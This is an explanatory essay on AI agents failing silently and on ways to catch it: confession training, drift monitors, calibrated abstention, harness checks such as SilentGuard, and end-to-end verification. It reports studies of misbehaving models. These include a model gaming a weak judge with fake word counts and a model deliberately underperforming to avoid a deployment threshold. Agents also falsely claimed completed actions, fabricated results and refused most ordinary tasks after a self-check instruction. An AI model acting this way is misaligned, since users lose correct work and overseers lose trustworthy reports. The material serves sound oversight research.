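Even when training penalizes wrong answers, a single reward still has to encourage correctness, helpfulness and honesty. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to separate honesty from the other two. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking had answered, another message asked it to write a report called a *confession*, listing every explicit and implicit instruction the answer should have satisfied, analyzing whether it had satisfied each one, and naming any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

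During training, a separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty and completeness. That score did not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model could break a rule, keep any reward this brought, and earn more by admitting it.

OpenAI then tested the model on tasks designed to induce misbehavior, such as inventing facts or tricking a test. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. Because that total includes cases in which the model behaved well, the share of violations it failed to confess is higher. If it broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess 22% of those violations.

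A model can in principle deceive its judge in a confession just as it can in an answer. To test this, OpenAI trained a model using a deliberately weak judge to grade both its answers and its confessions. One task called for sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. The judge accepted more and more wrong answers, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its violations.

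*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to how hard each task is. If a model has a 10% chance of writing a program that works and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, tricking the tests earns more reward on average. In the confession, the model only has to point to the trick, which a judge can easily verify. Honesty earns more reward there as long as the judge accepts a true admission more often than a false denial.

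This reasoning applies best to deliberate shortcuts. Most failures to confess came from confusion, when instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. The refund agent could sincerely list "refund the customer $40" as accomplished and cite the service's confirmation. It might add that the confirmation didn't state a unit, but only if it thought of that. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer a report's questions honestly and still leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

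Confessions can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations. Llama-3.3-70B confessed to four of these traits on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), confession rates varied greatly with the wording of the question, and a control model without any planted misbehavior described a specific bad goal. These models hadn't gone through OpenAI's confession training, so the rates may not apply to models that have, but the results are a reason to check confessions against the logs.

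Honesty training may also make the model worse at its main task, because it changes the network that performs that task. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the model does its main task.

### Does the training hold in new conditions?

Some evidence suggests that models trained to confess also admit kinds of misbehavior they didn't see in training. OpenAI tested confessions on tasks unlike those it had used to train them. *Split Personality Training* describes a related result, in which models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions also became more likely to admit hidden goals.

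Barak and colleagues also compared a newer model before and after confession training. After training, it admitted bad behavior more clearly on most tests but appeared to get worse on one. In that test, the model was told that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. The trained model often admitted to submitting wrong answers without saying that it had done so to stay below the limit.

All of these tests measure whether a model will admit something it could know about. But when a payment service silently changes its unit, the model may have nothing to admit. Training won't necessarily correct this, because OpenAI's confession judge doesn't know whether the model really complied. It rewards an account that the evidence supports, even if that evidence is misleading. Because the judge doesn't need an answer key, developers can add confessions to all kinds of training tasks, as Barak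 and colleagues propose, and so leave fewer conditions untrained. OpenAI had not yet tried this at large scale.

Further training can also change a model's honesty without changing its environment. Feng and colleagues found that models learn a behavior more consistently when the training examples follow a clear rule. In one experiment, the phrase "Thanks for the question" appeared in the training examples with no rule for when to use it, and its frequency after retraining ranged from 0% to 90%. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 retrained models followed the rule perfectly. This suggests that rewarding failure reports directly would make them more consistent than leaving them to chance, although the experiment tested only a polite phrase.

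The researchers also tried penalizing the model for drifting away from its original behavior on failed attempts. With this penalty, the retrained models admitted failure at much more similar rates. The smaller models solved fewer puzzles as a result, while a 7-billion-parameter model solved slightly more. Without the penalty, developers can't tell from an unchanged task score whether a new version of a model still reports its failures, so they need to measure both the score and how often the model admits failure after each round of training.

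## Can an agent or its monitor recognize unfamiliar conditions?

Training can reward an agent for reporting its doubts only if it has some. Under distribution shift, unfamiliar conditions might themselves serve as a warning. Using that warning involves two separate tasks. The first is detecting that a stream of inputs has changed, which a monitor does by comparing many recent inputs with older ones. The second is deciding whether a single case is too uncertain to act on.

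A system can succeed at one task and fail at the other. If the refund agent starts receiving requests in Portuguese, the stream has changed, but the agent may handle every request correctly. A single garbled request may be too uncertain to act on even though the stream looks unchanged.

### Detecting a change in the stream

Statisticians compare two collections of data with a *two-sample test*. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tried out many versions of this on images. Their best method works as follows:

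1. Take a sample of the original images and a sample of new ones. The hypothesis to test is that both come from the same distribution, p(x) = q(x).
2. Run every image through a classifier trained on the original data, and keep only the probabilities it assigns to the ten possible classes. This replaces hundreds or thousands of pixel values with ten numbers.
3. Compare the two samples on each of the ten numbers with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test finds the value *z* at which the share of old images at or below *z* differs most from the share of new ones. It then gives the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing had changed, called the *p-value*.
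4. Correct for the number of tests. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so divide the permitted false-alarm rate of 5% by ten, and raise an alarm only if the smallest p-value is below 0.5%.

How much data the method needs depends on the size of the shift. The table shows the share of shifts it detected.

| Size of shift | 20 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
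| Medium | 21% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 54% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

A shop that receives 50 refund requests a day would need 20 days to collect 1,000, and the agent could make many mistakes in that time. Shifts that affect only some inputs are also harder to detect. With 500 new images, the method detected 82% of shifts that altered every image but only 44% of those that altered one image in ten.

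A shift that triggers an alarm may be harmless. When Rabanser and colleagues applied their tests to MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, they detected a difference between the official training and test images. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which doesn't harm the classifier. To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, the researchers trained a second classifier to distinguish new images from old, picked the images it was most confident were new, and checked the original classifier's answers on those. This required correct labels for only 0.1% to 1% as many images as the sample contained.

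### From one test to continuous monitoring

A monitor that ran such a test on fresh data every day would raise a false alarm about once every 20 days, even if nothing changed. Designers of continuous monitors therefore control the average time until a false alarm and try to detect real changes quickly. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) applies this approach to language models. It points out that the change may lie in the model, its tools, the documents it retrieves or its refusal rules, as well as in what users write.

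Seegmiller and Preum (2026) found in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* that even moderate natural shifts in user prompts were associated with an average performance loss of 73%.

Text can change in many ways, and a monitor that checks for one kind of change may miss others. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) lets the monitor revise what it checks for as data arrive. This would normally invalidate the false-alarm guarantee, because a monitor that keeps trying new comparisons will eventually find a difference by chance. The paper preserves the guarantee by treating monitoring as a betting game.

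Before each new text arrives, the monitor uses earlier texts to choose a scoring function *f*, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere. The return on its bet, *r*, is the score of the new text minus the average score of a fixed set of texts from before any change. The monitor's wealth *M* starts at zero and grows by the rule

M(new) = (1 + M(old)) × (1 + λr),

where λ sets the size of the bet. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches a limit, say 1,000.

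If nothing has changed, the returns average about zero for any *f* the monitor chooses, so its wealth grows by about one unit per text on average. The average time to a false alarm is therefore at least about 1,000 texts. If a change makes every return 0.4 and λ is 0.5, each text adds one unit and then increases the total by 20%, so the monitor reaches the limit after 29 texts. The guarantee strictly holds only as the comparison set becomes very large, but a set of 30 texts was enough in the experiments.

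One experiment tested monitors on clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe at the University of California, San Francisco, and on clinicians' edits to those notes. The researchers knew when the scribe's model had changed. Monitors that revised their measure detected the update much faster than those with a fixed one. In one version, a language model proposed yes-or-no questions to track, and the answers showed that clinicians were restructuring notes and deleting unnecessary content less often. Many of the rheumatologists who used the scribe said that the update had improved its notes, so although the monitor correctly detected a change, a warning of failure would have been a false alarm.

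Customers can also check whether a provider has changed the model behind its service. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a two-sample test on the probabilities a model assigns to the first token (a word or part of one) of its answer. The test can detect a single step of additional training, and it revealed dozens of unexplained changes across hundreds of services.

### Changes that inputs can't reveal

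Suppose the shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14, but nobody updates the agent's instructions. Customers haven't heard about the change either, so they write the same emails as before. This is a concept shift, in which the right answers change but the distribution of requests does not.

Any statistic that a monitor calculates from the requests alone then has exactly the same distribution before and after the change. The chance of an alarm stays at the false-alarm rate, however many emails the monitor compares. Adding the agent's confidence or its decisions doesn't help, because an unchanged agent derives both from the same requests.

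The monitor needs some information about the right answers. If the agent approves 300 refunds a month and 90 of them now break the policy, an employee who checks ten random approvals against the current rules has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7^10) of finding at least one mistake.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reduces the need for such checks by combining a small number of human labels with a second model's predictions. In one test, a general model's predictions were used to help monitor a medical model as questions from another field were gradually added. For the refund policy, the human labels would be essential, because a second model that hadn't seen the new rules would make the same mistakes as the agent. Ordinary work can also produce information about right answers. The clinicians' edits, for example, show what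 an expert thought was wrong with each draft.

The change would be visible if the agent read the current policy before each decision, because the policy would then be part of its input.

### When is one case too uncertain?

To abstain sensibly, an agent needs a confidence estimate and a threshold below which it doesn't answer. Its confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the agent is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The threshold determines the *answer rate*, the share of cases the agent answers. Users care most about the *error among answered cases*, the probability that an answer the agent gives is wrong. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate and, if confidence is informative, this error too.

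Suppose an agent answers 800 of 1,000 tasks with an average confidence of 95% and gets 40 of those wrong, an error rate of 5%. Conditions then change. The agent answers 800 of the next 1,000 tasks with the same average confidence, but gets 160 of them wrong, an error rate of 20%. It abstained 200 times in both periods, so a manager who watches the number of abstentions gets no warning. The agent is now overconfident by 15 percentage points, but the manager can calculate this only by finding out which answers were wrong.

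### What conformal methods guarantee

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of possible answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if the model's confidence is poorly calibrated.

To build such a system, a designer could take 99 past cases with known answers, score how badly the model's prediction fits the right answer in each, and use the 90th-lowest score as a cutoff. For a new case, the set includes every answer that scores at or below the cutoff. The guarantee assumes that the new case is *exchangeable* with the old ones, meaning that all orderings of the 100 cases are equally likely. The score of the new case's right answer is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so the set includes that answer with a probability of 90/100.

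Distribution shift breaks this assumption. After the refund period changes, the right answer to many requests is a refusal, to which the agent assigns a very low probability. Scores for the new cases then fall among the worst far more often than one time in ten, so the 90% guarantee no longer holds.

Even without a shift, the guarantee covers the average over all cases, not the average over only the cases where the agent acts. Suppose the agent acts only when the set contains a single answer, which happens in 50 of 100 cases. If all ten sets that miss the right answer are among those 50, the agent is wrong in 20% of the cases where it acts.

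A method called *Learn-then-Test* directly controls the error rate among answered cases. In one common version, the designer tests candidate thresholds, from strictest to most permissive, on past cases that were not used to choose them. The designer calculates an upper confidence limit on the error rate at each threshold and keeps the last threshold before that limit exceeds the target. Strict targets require a lot of data. To show with 90% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, an agent must give at least 45 answers without a mistake, because an agent with a 5% error rate would do that about 10% of the time (0.95^45 ≈ 0.099). This guarantee also assumes exchangeability.

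### Abstention in ten shifted environments

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens to abstention when that assumption fails. It used small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as topics for customers' messages. It set the thresholds on familiar tasks and two stand-in shifts, then tested the models in ten other shifted environments. These included banking requests with 77 categories, changes in how often each option was the correct answer, requests that fit none of the categories, and reordered or reworded options.

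One environment lacked the right option, so every answer there was wrong. The main comparison covers the other nine environments, with three training runs each, for a total of 27 tests per model. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among answered cases. Each cell gives the result for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, then the 4-billion-parameter model.

| Basis for abstaining | Answer rate | Error among answered cases | Tests over target |
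|---|---|---|---|
| Learned uncertainty score | 37.9% / 55.8% | 6.4% / 4.8% | 5 / 3 |
| Maximum probability | 43.4% / 55.5% | 16.0% / 7.7% | 15 / 5 |
| Conformal sets | 53.6% / 73.8% | 24.5% / 12.1% | 14 / 9 |

*Maximum probability* is the probability the model gives to its preferred option. The learned score comes from a simple statistical model that predicts mistakes from this probability and other signals, such as the gap between the top two options and the number of options. Both used the same Learn-then-Test procedure.

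The two scores ranked cases by their risk of error almost equally well, so ranking explains little of the learned score's advantage. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single threshold on the maximum probability doesn't carry over between tasks with very different numbers of options. The conformal sets did badly partly because they guarantee something other than what was measured.

The researchers also measured how far each input was from familiar ones and applied a more cautious threshold to the unfamiliar inputs. This *routing* changed little, because the cautious threshold was seldom stricter than the ordinary one. Distance alone was also a poor predictor of mistakes, separating wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.54 for the smaller model and 0.50 for the larger, where 0.5 is chance. Some unfamiliar tasks were easy, and the models gave confident wrong answers to some questions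 that looked familiar.

No threshold helps much when the most confident answers are wrong. On the banking requests and a set of financial tweets, the smaller model got 30% to 60% of its decisions wrong even among the 5% it was most confident about. When the right option was missing, the full SHIFT-JEV procedure abstained only about 40% of the time with either model. An agent that lacks a suitable tool could similarly pick a wrong one.

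Detecting changes in the stream was easier, but success depended on the signal monitored. When only the frequency of the right answers changed, monitors that tracked confidence or input distance detected at most 1% of the shifts. A monitor that compared how often the model chose each answer with earlier frequencies detected 95% and 99%, after about 36 inputs, but it also raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of unchanged streams. If a bad batch of kettles led the refund agent to approve more claims than usual, such a monitor might detect the increase.

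An alarm about the stream can also make individual decisions more cautious. When the system switched to the stricter threshold after an alarm, the share of exam-question streams that exceeded the error target fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

These models are much smaller than those that run most agents, and the advantage of the learned score appeared after additional training. Without that training, maximum probability kept the larger model within the target in every test. With a stricter target of 5%, the full procedure usually couldn't certify any threshold and abstained on almost everything, so it avoided errors by doing almost no work.

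### Agents in changing simulated environments

In a long task, an agent may have to look for signs of change instead of waiting for them to appear in its input. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?*, Han, Qian and colleagues (2026) put eleven models in charge of a simulated lending company's finances for 132 months. Each month, the agent could consult tools about the company and the economy and then take one action: close the books to get accurate accounts, ask for funding, or do nothing. The run ended if the company's cash fell below zero.

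Han and colleagues report that only 16% of the runs lasted the full 132 months, although the rates they list for individual models average 19%. Most failures came between months 40 and 60, when the economy turned from favorable to adverse. Two experienced finance professionals both kept the company in business. They closed the books in 94% of months and built a large cash reserve early.

GPT-5.4, which survived none of its runs, did nothing in 99.1% of months. It examined the company at the start, reasoned from increasingly old data until month 27, and then stopped engaging with the task. Llama-3.3-70B raised no money, yet its cash grew from $15 million to a peak of about $39 million before running out. During the good years, nothing in its results indicated that the strategy would fail. The largest Qwen model consulted forecasts and market data throughout but never closed the books, so it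 had no accurate accounts to check its plan against.

The benchmark measures preparation as well as recognition. The tool for market conditions gives no forecast, cash-flow projections depend on the agent's own assumptions, and new funding takes one to six months to arrive, so an agent that noticed the downturn immediately could still go bankrupt. A small Qwen model survived 80% of its runs, more than any larger model. These rankings are uncertain because each model had only about five runs.

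Noticing a change helps only if the agent then adjusts its behavior. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had models collect keys and reach a door on a grid while hazards spread and the reliability of the models' moves changed. Although the agent's log announced changes in the environment, four leading models of the time succeeded in only 22% to 50% of episodes, depending on the model and grid size. Some stuck to early guesses about the rules and didn't adjust after a change. The game also had hidden rules and unreliable observations, so these rates don't show how much of the difficulty came from the changes.

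### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also remain capable in new conditions and still do the wrong thing. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent usually ignored it and continued skillfully to the end.

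They call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its abilities in the new environment but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. In their formal definition, the agent earns little reward, yet its behavior is easier to explain as pursuing some other reward than as following a policy with no goal.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies the idea to AI assistants, which would competently pursue something their designers had not intended rather than break down. For example, if nearly every claim in the refund agent's training was valid, it may have learned to satisfy customers rather than apply the policy. It would then approve claims outside the refund period quickly and politely, and would have no reason to flag a problem.

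Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested whether an agent's uncertainty could reveal the problem in CoinRun. Their agent asked for help whenever it was unusually uncertain about its next action. The help came from an expert agent trained with the coin in random places. The first agent rarely asked when it came across the misplaced coin. It mostly asked after reaching the far wall, where the coin had been in training, so the warning usually came after the mistake.

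Asking for help improved the agent's results, but asking at random moments, at the same overall rate, worked significantly better, probably because some of those requests came early enough to be useful. Methods for detecting unusual images, or unusual patterns in the agent's internal representation of them, did only about as well as random requests.

To see what information was available, Trinh and colleagues then trained two programs on the test levels to decide when to ask. The program given the raw image asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program given only the agent's internal representation asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% without it. The researchers conclude that the agent didn't represent the coin at all. A language model represents much more of its input than this small game-playing agent does, so it may detect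 a problem sooner. But a monitor that relies on an agent's internal state can't detect what that state leaves out.

More varied training can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. The researchers could apply this remedy easily because they knew which feature to vary.

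## How can the surrounding software turn hidden errors into signals?

A monitor that has access only to the agent's information will often miss the same errors as the agent. The harness is better placed to catch them because it can send its own queries, read the databases that the agent's actions change, and hold back a result. In Kraishan's trials, agents noticed explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values, and Kaynar and colleagues found less fabrication when a tool denied a request than when it returned part of the data. These findings suggest that the harness should convert wrong content into an explicit error before it reaches the model.

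Recognizing wrong content is the hard part. Software can check the request, the returned values, how several results relate to each other, or the state of the world after the agent acts.

### Rejecting requests that don't fit

The earliest check is at the tool's interface, where a strict tool rejects any request that its schema doesn't allow. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested 15 public research APIs with small mistakes that an agent might make. Eleven accepted at least one such mistake and returned a normal-looking result. Ten ignored a filter with a slightly wrong name. One of these, the chemistry database ChEMBL, reported 2,921,148 matches instead of 4,225. Three APIs ignored a filter whose value contained a typo. Six of 14 returned fewer records per page than requested, with no error.

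If a service doesn't reject unknown parameter names, a harness can do so by checking each request against the service's published list and returning an error if a name isn't on it. In the same study, seven open-weight models answered counting questions with nine of these APIs, using documentation in which the researchers had changed one filter name. Without a guard, the agents gave a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. The parameter check alone reduced this to 21.0% and raised the share of correct answers from 3.5% to 70.8%. The error message listed the permitted names, so the agent could often pick the right one and continue.

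Wrong parameter values can be as troublesome as wrong names. In *SilentProbe*, Li and colleagues gave twelve models ordinary tasks with tool parameters that accept only certain terms. When the tool's description gave only a few examples of these terms, the models chose a wrong one in all 88 attempts. They noticed the resulting silent failure in 12% of cases and never repaired it. In 41% of cases, they falsely told the user that nothing matched. After the researchers put the full list of terms into the schema, none of 89 attempts failed.

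A list in the schema gives the model the right terms and lets software reject wrong ones. Most of the gain probably came from giving the model the terms, since models used the right one 88% to 91% of the time when a description listed them all in prose. Several of the researchers work for the company whose service carried the calls, and that company publishes schemas of this kind.

Tools should also report when a result is incomplete. If a search returns 100 of 250 rows, including both numbers in the result lets the harness fetch the rest or raise an error.

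None of this would have helped the customer with the kettle, because the refund request contains a known field with a numeric value, which is all the schema requires. The payment company changed the field's unit but kept its name. If it had renamed the field to "amount_cents", the old request would have become invalid. In a similar case from the study of research APIs, agents received the correct name of a date filter on iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, but a date format that the service silently ignores. The parameter check accepted the name, and every answer was wrong.

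### Range and unit checks

A second kind of check tests the values. The harness could reject any refund below $1 or above $500. The reply "refund of 40 succeeded" doesn't include a unit, so the harness's developers have to specify one. If they also assumed dollars, 40 is within the limits and the reply passes.

If the reply does include the unit, the rule catches the 40-cent refund but misses the one for a $400 espresso machine, for which the customer would get $4. Range checks work well for finding impossible values but are much less effective against values that are wrong but ordinary, such as the corrupted numbers in Kraishan's trials.

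Software can also learn rules from past results, for instance that a price is always positive or that two fields add up to a third. Such rules can be wrong, especially when they rest on few examples. The study of research APIs estimates the false-alarm rate of a rule that held in *n* clean examples as 1/(*n* + 2), so a rule needs 98 examples before the estimate falls to 1%. Learned rules helped little in its main experiment, where services returned plausible but wrong counts. They raised an alarm in 3.5% of the runs with a fault and 6.2% of the runs without one.

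### Checking results against each other

An *invariant* is a relation that must hold if everything is working, so software can test it without knowing the right answer. SilentGuard, the system that the same study introduces, uses one for counts. Suppose an agent asks the shop's database how many kettle orders customers returned. The harness sends two more queries and tests whether

N(kettle and returned) + N(kettle and not returned) = N(kettle).

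If the shop has sold 1,000 kettles and 80 were returned, a working database counts 80 returned and 920 not returned, which add up to 1,000. If the database ignores the condition about returns, both counts are 1,000 and the total is 2,000. The harness repeats the test for every condition in the query, using two extra queries each time.

The identity can't reveal a mistake that the service makes consistently. Suppose the database counts every order whose status begins with "return", including those marked "return requested". It then leaves those same orders out of the second count, so the sum is still correct. The identity can also cause false alarms if some orders have no status and so appear in neither count, or if the total changes between queries.

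Invariants for the refund have the same weakness. The rule that refunds never exceed the price paid still holds when the customer gets 40 cents. So does the rule that the shop's balance must fall by the amount of the refund, if the payment service reports both figures in cents. A useful invariant has to compare records from two systems that don't share the mistake, such as the payment record and the original order.

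### Evidence and the power to block

Once a check fails, something has to act on it. The SilentGuard paper tested several ways to do this on 36 tasks that asked how many records in a synthetic catalog matched two or three conditions. The tests introduced six kinds of fault into the catalog's server, each of which returned a success code with a wrong count on every call. Without a guard, seven open-weight models answered wrongly in 74.0% of the runs with a fault.

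One set of tests used an AI judge to assess each count. The judge always saw the task, the request and the response, and in some versions it also saw the results of the harness's extra queries. Its verdict was either advice to the agent or a command that the harness enforced. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| What the judge saw | Judge advised the agent | Harness blocked rejected counts |
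|---|---|---|
| Task, request and response | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| The same, plus the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Letting the judge block a count achieved almost nothing when it couldn't see the extra queries, because it had no grounds for rejecting a plausible count. Showing it the extra queries without letting it block the count achieved just as little. That judge flagged 82.4% of the runs with a fault, but the agent still reported the count in 77.4% of the flagged runs.

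When an early version of the harness issued a plain warning, the agents' stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, so the agents had not simply overlooked the problem. Many seem to have treated a number as the only acceptable reply. With the final version of the check, a warning alone left 70.1% of answers wrong. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the share fell to 18.2%, though it ranged from 0% to 59% across models.

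SilentGuard lets the harness decide whether to accept a result. If a result fails an exact check, the harness repeats the same call. If the second result also fails, the harness removes the count from the response and notifies the agent that the number could not be verified. It then accepts only a count that has passed the check, and after two rejected answers it reports that the count cannot be determined. Wrong answers fell to 1.7%, and no model's rate exceeded 4%.

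Hiding the number makes a difference. In a version that left the failed count visible, 8.8% of answers were wrong. In about half of these cases, the agent kept trying other queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count even though the query answered a different question.

Three newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, had similar trouble. Without a guard, Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of runs. A warning reduced Sol's error rate to 11.3%, but it reduced Terra's only from 62.3% to 53.9% and didn't reduce Luna's at all. With SilentGuard, none of the three exceeded 1.4%. Telling these models to run the check themselves also prevented most wrong answers, but their accuracy on tasks without a fault fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused to answer most of those tasks.

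### What withholding costs

SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mainly by giving none. In runs with a fault, the share of correct answers fell from 16.4% to 2.4%. How much this matters depends on how often faults occur. SilentGuard's developers combined their results for runs with and without faults to estimate what would happen if a quarter of runs had one:

| | Answer rate | Wrong among answered | Right answers per 1,000 tasks | Wrong answers per 1,000 tasks |
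|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 90% | 24.6% | about 680 | about 220 |
| Judge that advises | 91% | 24.0% | about 690 | about 220 |
| SilentGuard | 67% | 3.3% | about 650 | about 20 |

The last two columns follow from the first two. SilentGuard gives up about 30 right answers per 1,000 tasks and avoids about 200 wrong ones, which is a good trade for almost any use.

The estimate assumes faults that the check can detect. After finalizing the method, the researchers wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%, and correct answers fell by half. In one new fault, the catalog matched word stems instead of whole words, and the check never detected it.

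The researchers also tried a harness that recalculates a failed count using a different method. On the new faults, it returned 79 right answers and 102 wrong ones out of 216, while SilentGuard returned 41 right and 53 wrong. The harness labeled 49 of its wrong repairs as verified, which turned detected errors back into silent failures and made the wrong answers more convincing.

### The end-to-end argument

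All these checks apply to single calls. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why checks along the way can't replace one at the end. Its main example is a program that copies a file between computers. A disk may misread the file, software may copy it badly, the network may change some bits, and either computer may crash, so a network that catches every changed bit removes only one of these threats.

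The program therefore needs its own final check. It reads the finished copy back from the second disk, computes a checksum (a short number that depends on the whole file) and compares it with the original's. If the two differ, it starts again. A more reliable network then makes restarts rarer but doesn't affect whether the final copy is correct.

A network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had no such check. It verified each packet on every hop between gateways (the computers that link local networks), so programmers assumed transmission was reliable. But one gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data within its memory, where the packets had no protection. These swaps gradually corrupted the source files of an operating system, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old printouts.

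Saltzer and colleagues also apply the argument to acknowledgments. A network can confirm that it delivered a message, but the sender usually wants to know whether the recipient acted on it, and only the receiving application can report that. Similarly, "refund of 40 succeeded" confirms that the payment service processed a request, but not that the customer got $40.

As a final check on the refund, the harness reads the payment record and compares it with the order. The record shows $0.40 and the order shows $40.00, so the harness returns an error to the agent or alerts the staff. The expected amount has to come from the order database. If the harness instead compares the record with the agent's request, it may find 40 in both places and approve the payment.

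Even this comparison won't catch a refund the customer wasn't entitled to, or a wrong price in the order database. The payment record also isn't quite the end of the process, since the customer wants money in a bank account. Saltzer and colleagues warn that designers must identify the ends carefully.

Relying on a final check is riskier for agents than for file transfers, because a program can copy a file again but a shop may be unable to recover a mistaken $4,000 refund. The harness has to check the amount of such a payment before sending it. Early checks also save work. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, all 100 succeed only 37% of the time (0.99^100), so an agent that learns of mistakes only at the end will often have to start over. Saltzer and colleagues accept lower-level checks for this second reason, to improve performance.

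### Runs that look complete but leave the wrong state

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an error that a final check can find. A guest asks an AI travel agent to add a request for a quiet room to a hotel booking. The agent looks up the reservation and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

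ThinkingBox is a test environment in which agents carry out 507 tasks for fictional companies, such as changing bookings, handling insurance claims and granting staff access to software. After each run, it compares the records with the end state the task requires. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) examined 79,853 failed ThinkingBox runs by 12 models to measure how many of the failures weaker checks would miss.

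| Signs of success | Share of failed runs that showed them |
|---|---|
| The agent ended the conversation with a reply and no open question | 84.9% |
| It had also called a tool that changes records | 80.9% |
| The last tool response also contained no explicit error | 67.2% |

A monitor that looked only for these signs would have missed two thirds of the failures. Comparing records revealed wrong values in 77.6% of the failed runs, unintended extra changes in 43.3%, and missing changes in 25.4%.

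However, the 67.2% is not a rate of silent failure. The last check covers only the final tool response, and many runs contained an earlier error that a better monitor could have used. In the researchers' classification, an average of 79.9% of a model's failures involved a tool error, an unmet precondition or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent didn't recover. The signs of success also don't include the agent claiming success, so some agents may have told the customer about a problem. The benchmark excludes tasks with several defensible outcomes, so the figures may not apply to such tasks.

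Still, the agent may not tell the user about a recorded error. In one run, an employee of a fictional bank asked for permission to edit data in a program to which he had read-only access. The access tool returned an error because he already had some kind of access. The agent told him that it had updated his access, then ended the conversation.

Microsoft recommends checking the records rather than the sequence of tool calls, since agents can reach the right result in several ways. This is easy in a benchmark, where someone has written down the correct end state. A shop has no prewritten end state for a new request, but its harness can check the result against the order and the shop's rules. For a refund request, there should be one new refund for that order, in the expected amount, and no other change. *Agent-Diff* (2026) compares the entire environment before and after a run, so it also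 detects changes to unrelated records. In a live shop, other customers and employees change records at the same time, so the harness would need to know which changes the agent made.

### Checking an answer against its sources

When an agent produces an answer, there is no changed record to read back, but software can still test whether the answer follows from what the tools returned. Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor that does this. In their first version, a language model judged whether the final answer was fabricated. It issued 118 vetoes, of which 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected right ones. The model could not verify the answers, so it judged little more than how they looked.

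The revised monitor leaves most of the work to ordinary code and has four stages:

1. *Grounding.* Code extracts the main values in the answer and objects if none of them appears in any tool output.
2. *Surfacing.* If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
3. *Recomputation.* For sums, averages and counts, code recalculates the result from the rows that the agent retrieved. It does this before the first stage can issue a veto, because a correct total may not appear in any tool output.
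4. *Drift.* A language model checks only whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

A veto sends the answer back with an explanation, and the agent can revise and resubmit it once. A mistaken veto therefore doesn't necessarily eliminate a correct answer.

In runs with a planned tool fault, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, and the share of correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. Without the fourth stage, the figures were 13.4% and 54.7%. The two Llama models improved the most. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less, but its share of correct answers also fell by 5.7 percentage points.

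Besides the final check, the full monitor included a supervisor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reviewed every step after the first error and could give the agent instructions for its next step. The supervisor was a stronger model than any of the agents, so part of the improvement may come from its advice rather than from the final check.

The monitor helped least with truncated data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. Truncated data doesn't produce the error that triggers the supervisor, and the wrong total passes the code's check because it matches the rows the agent received. The refund agent's report would also pass, since the number 40 appears in the payment service's reply.

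### Tasks with nothing exact to check
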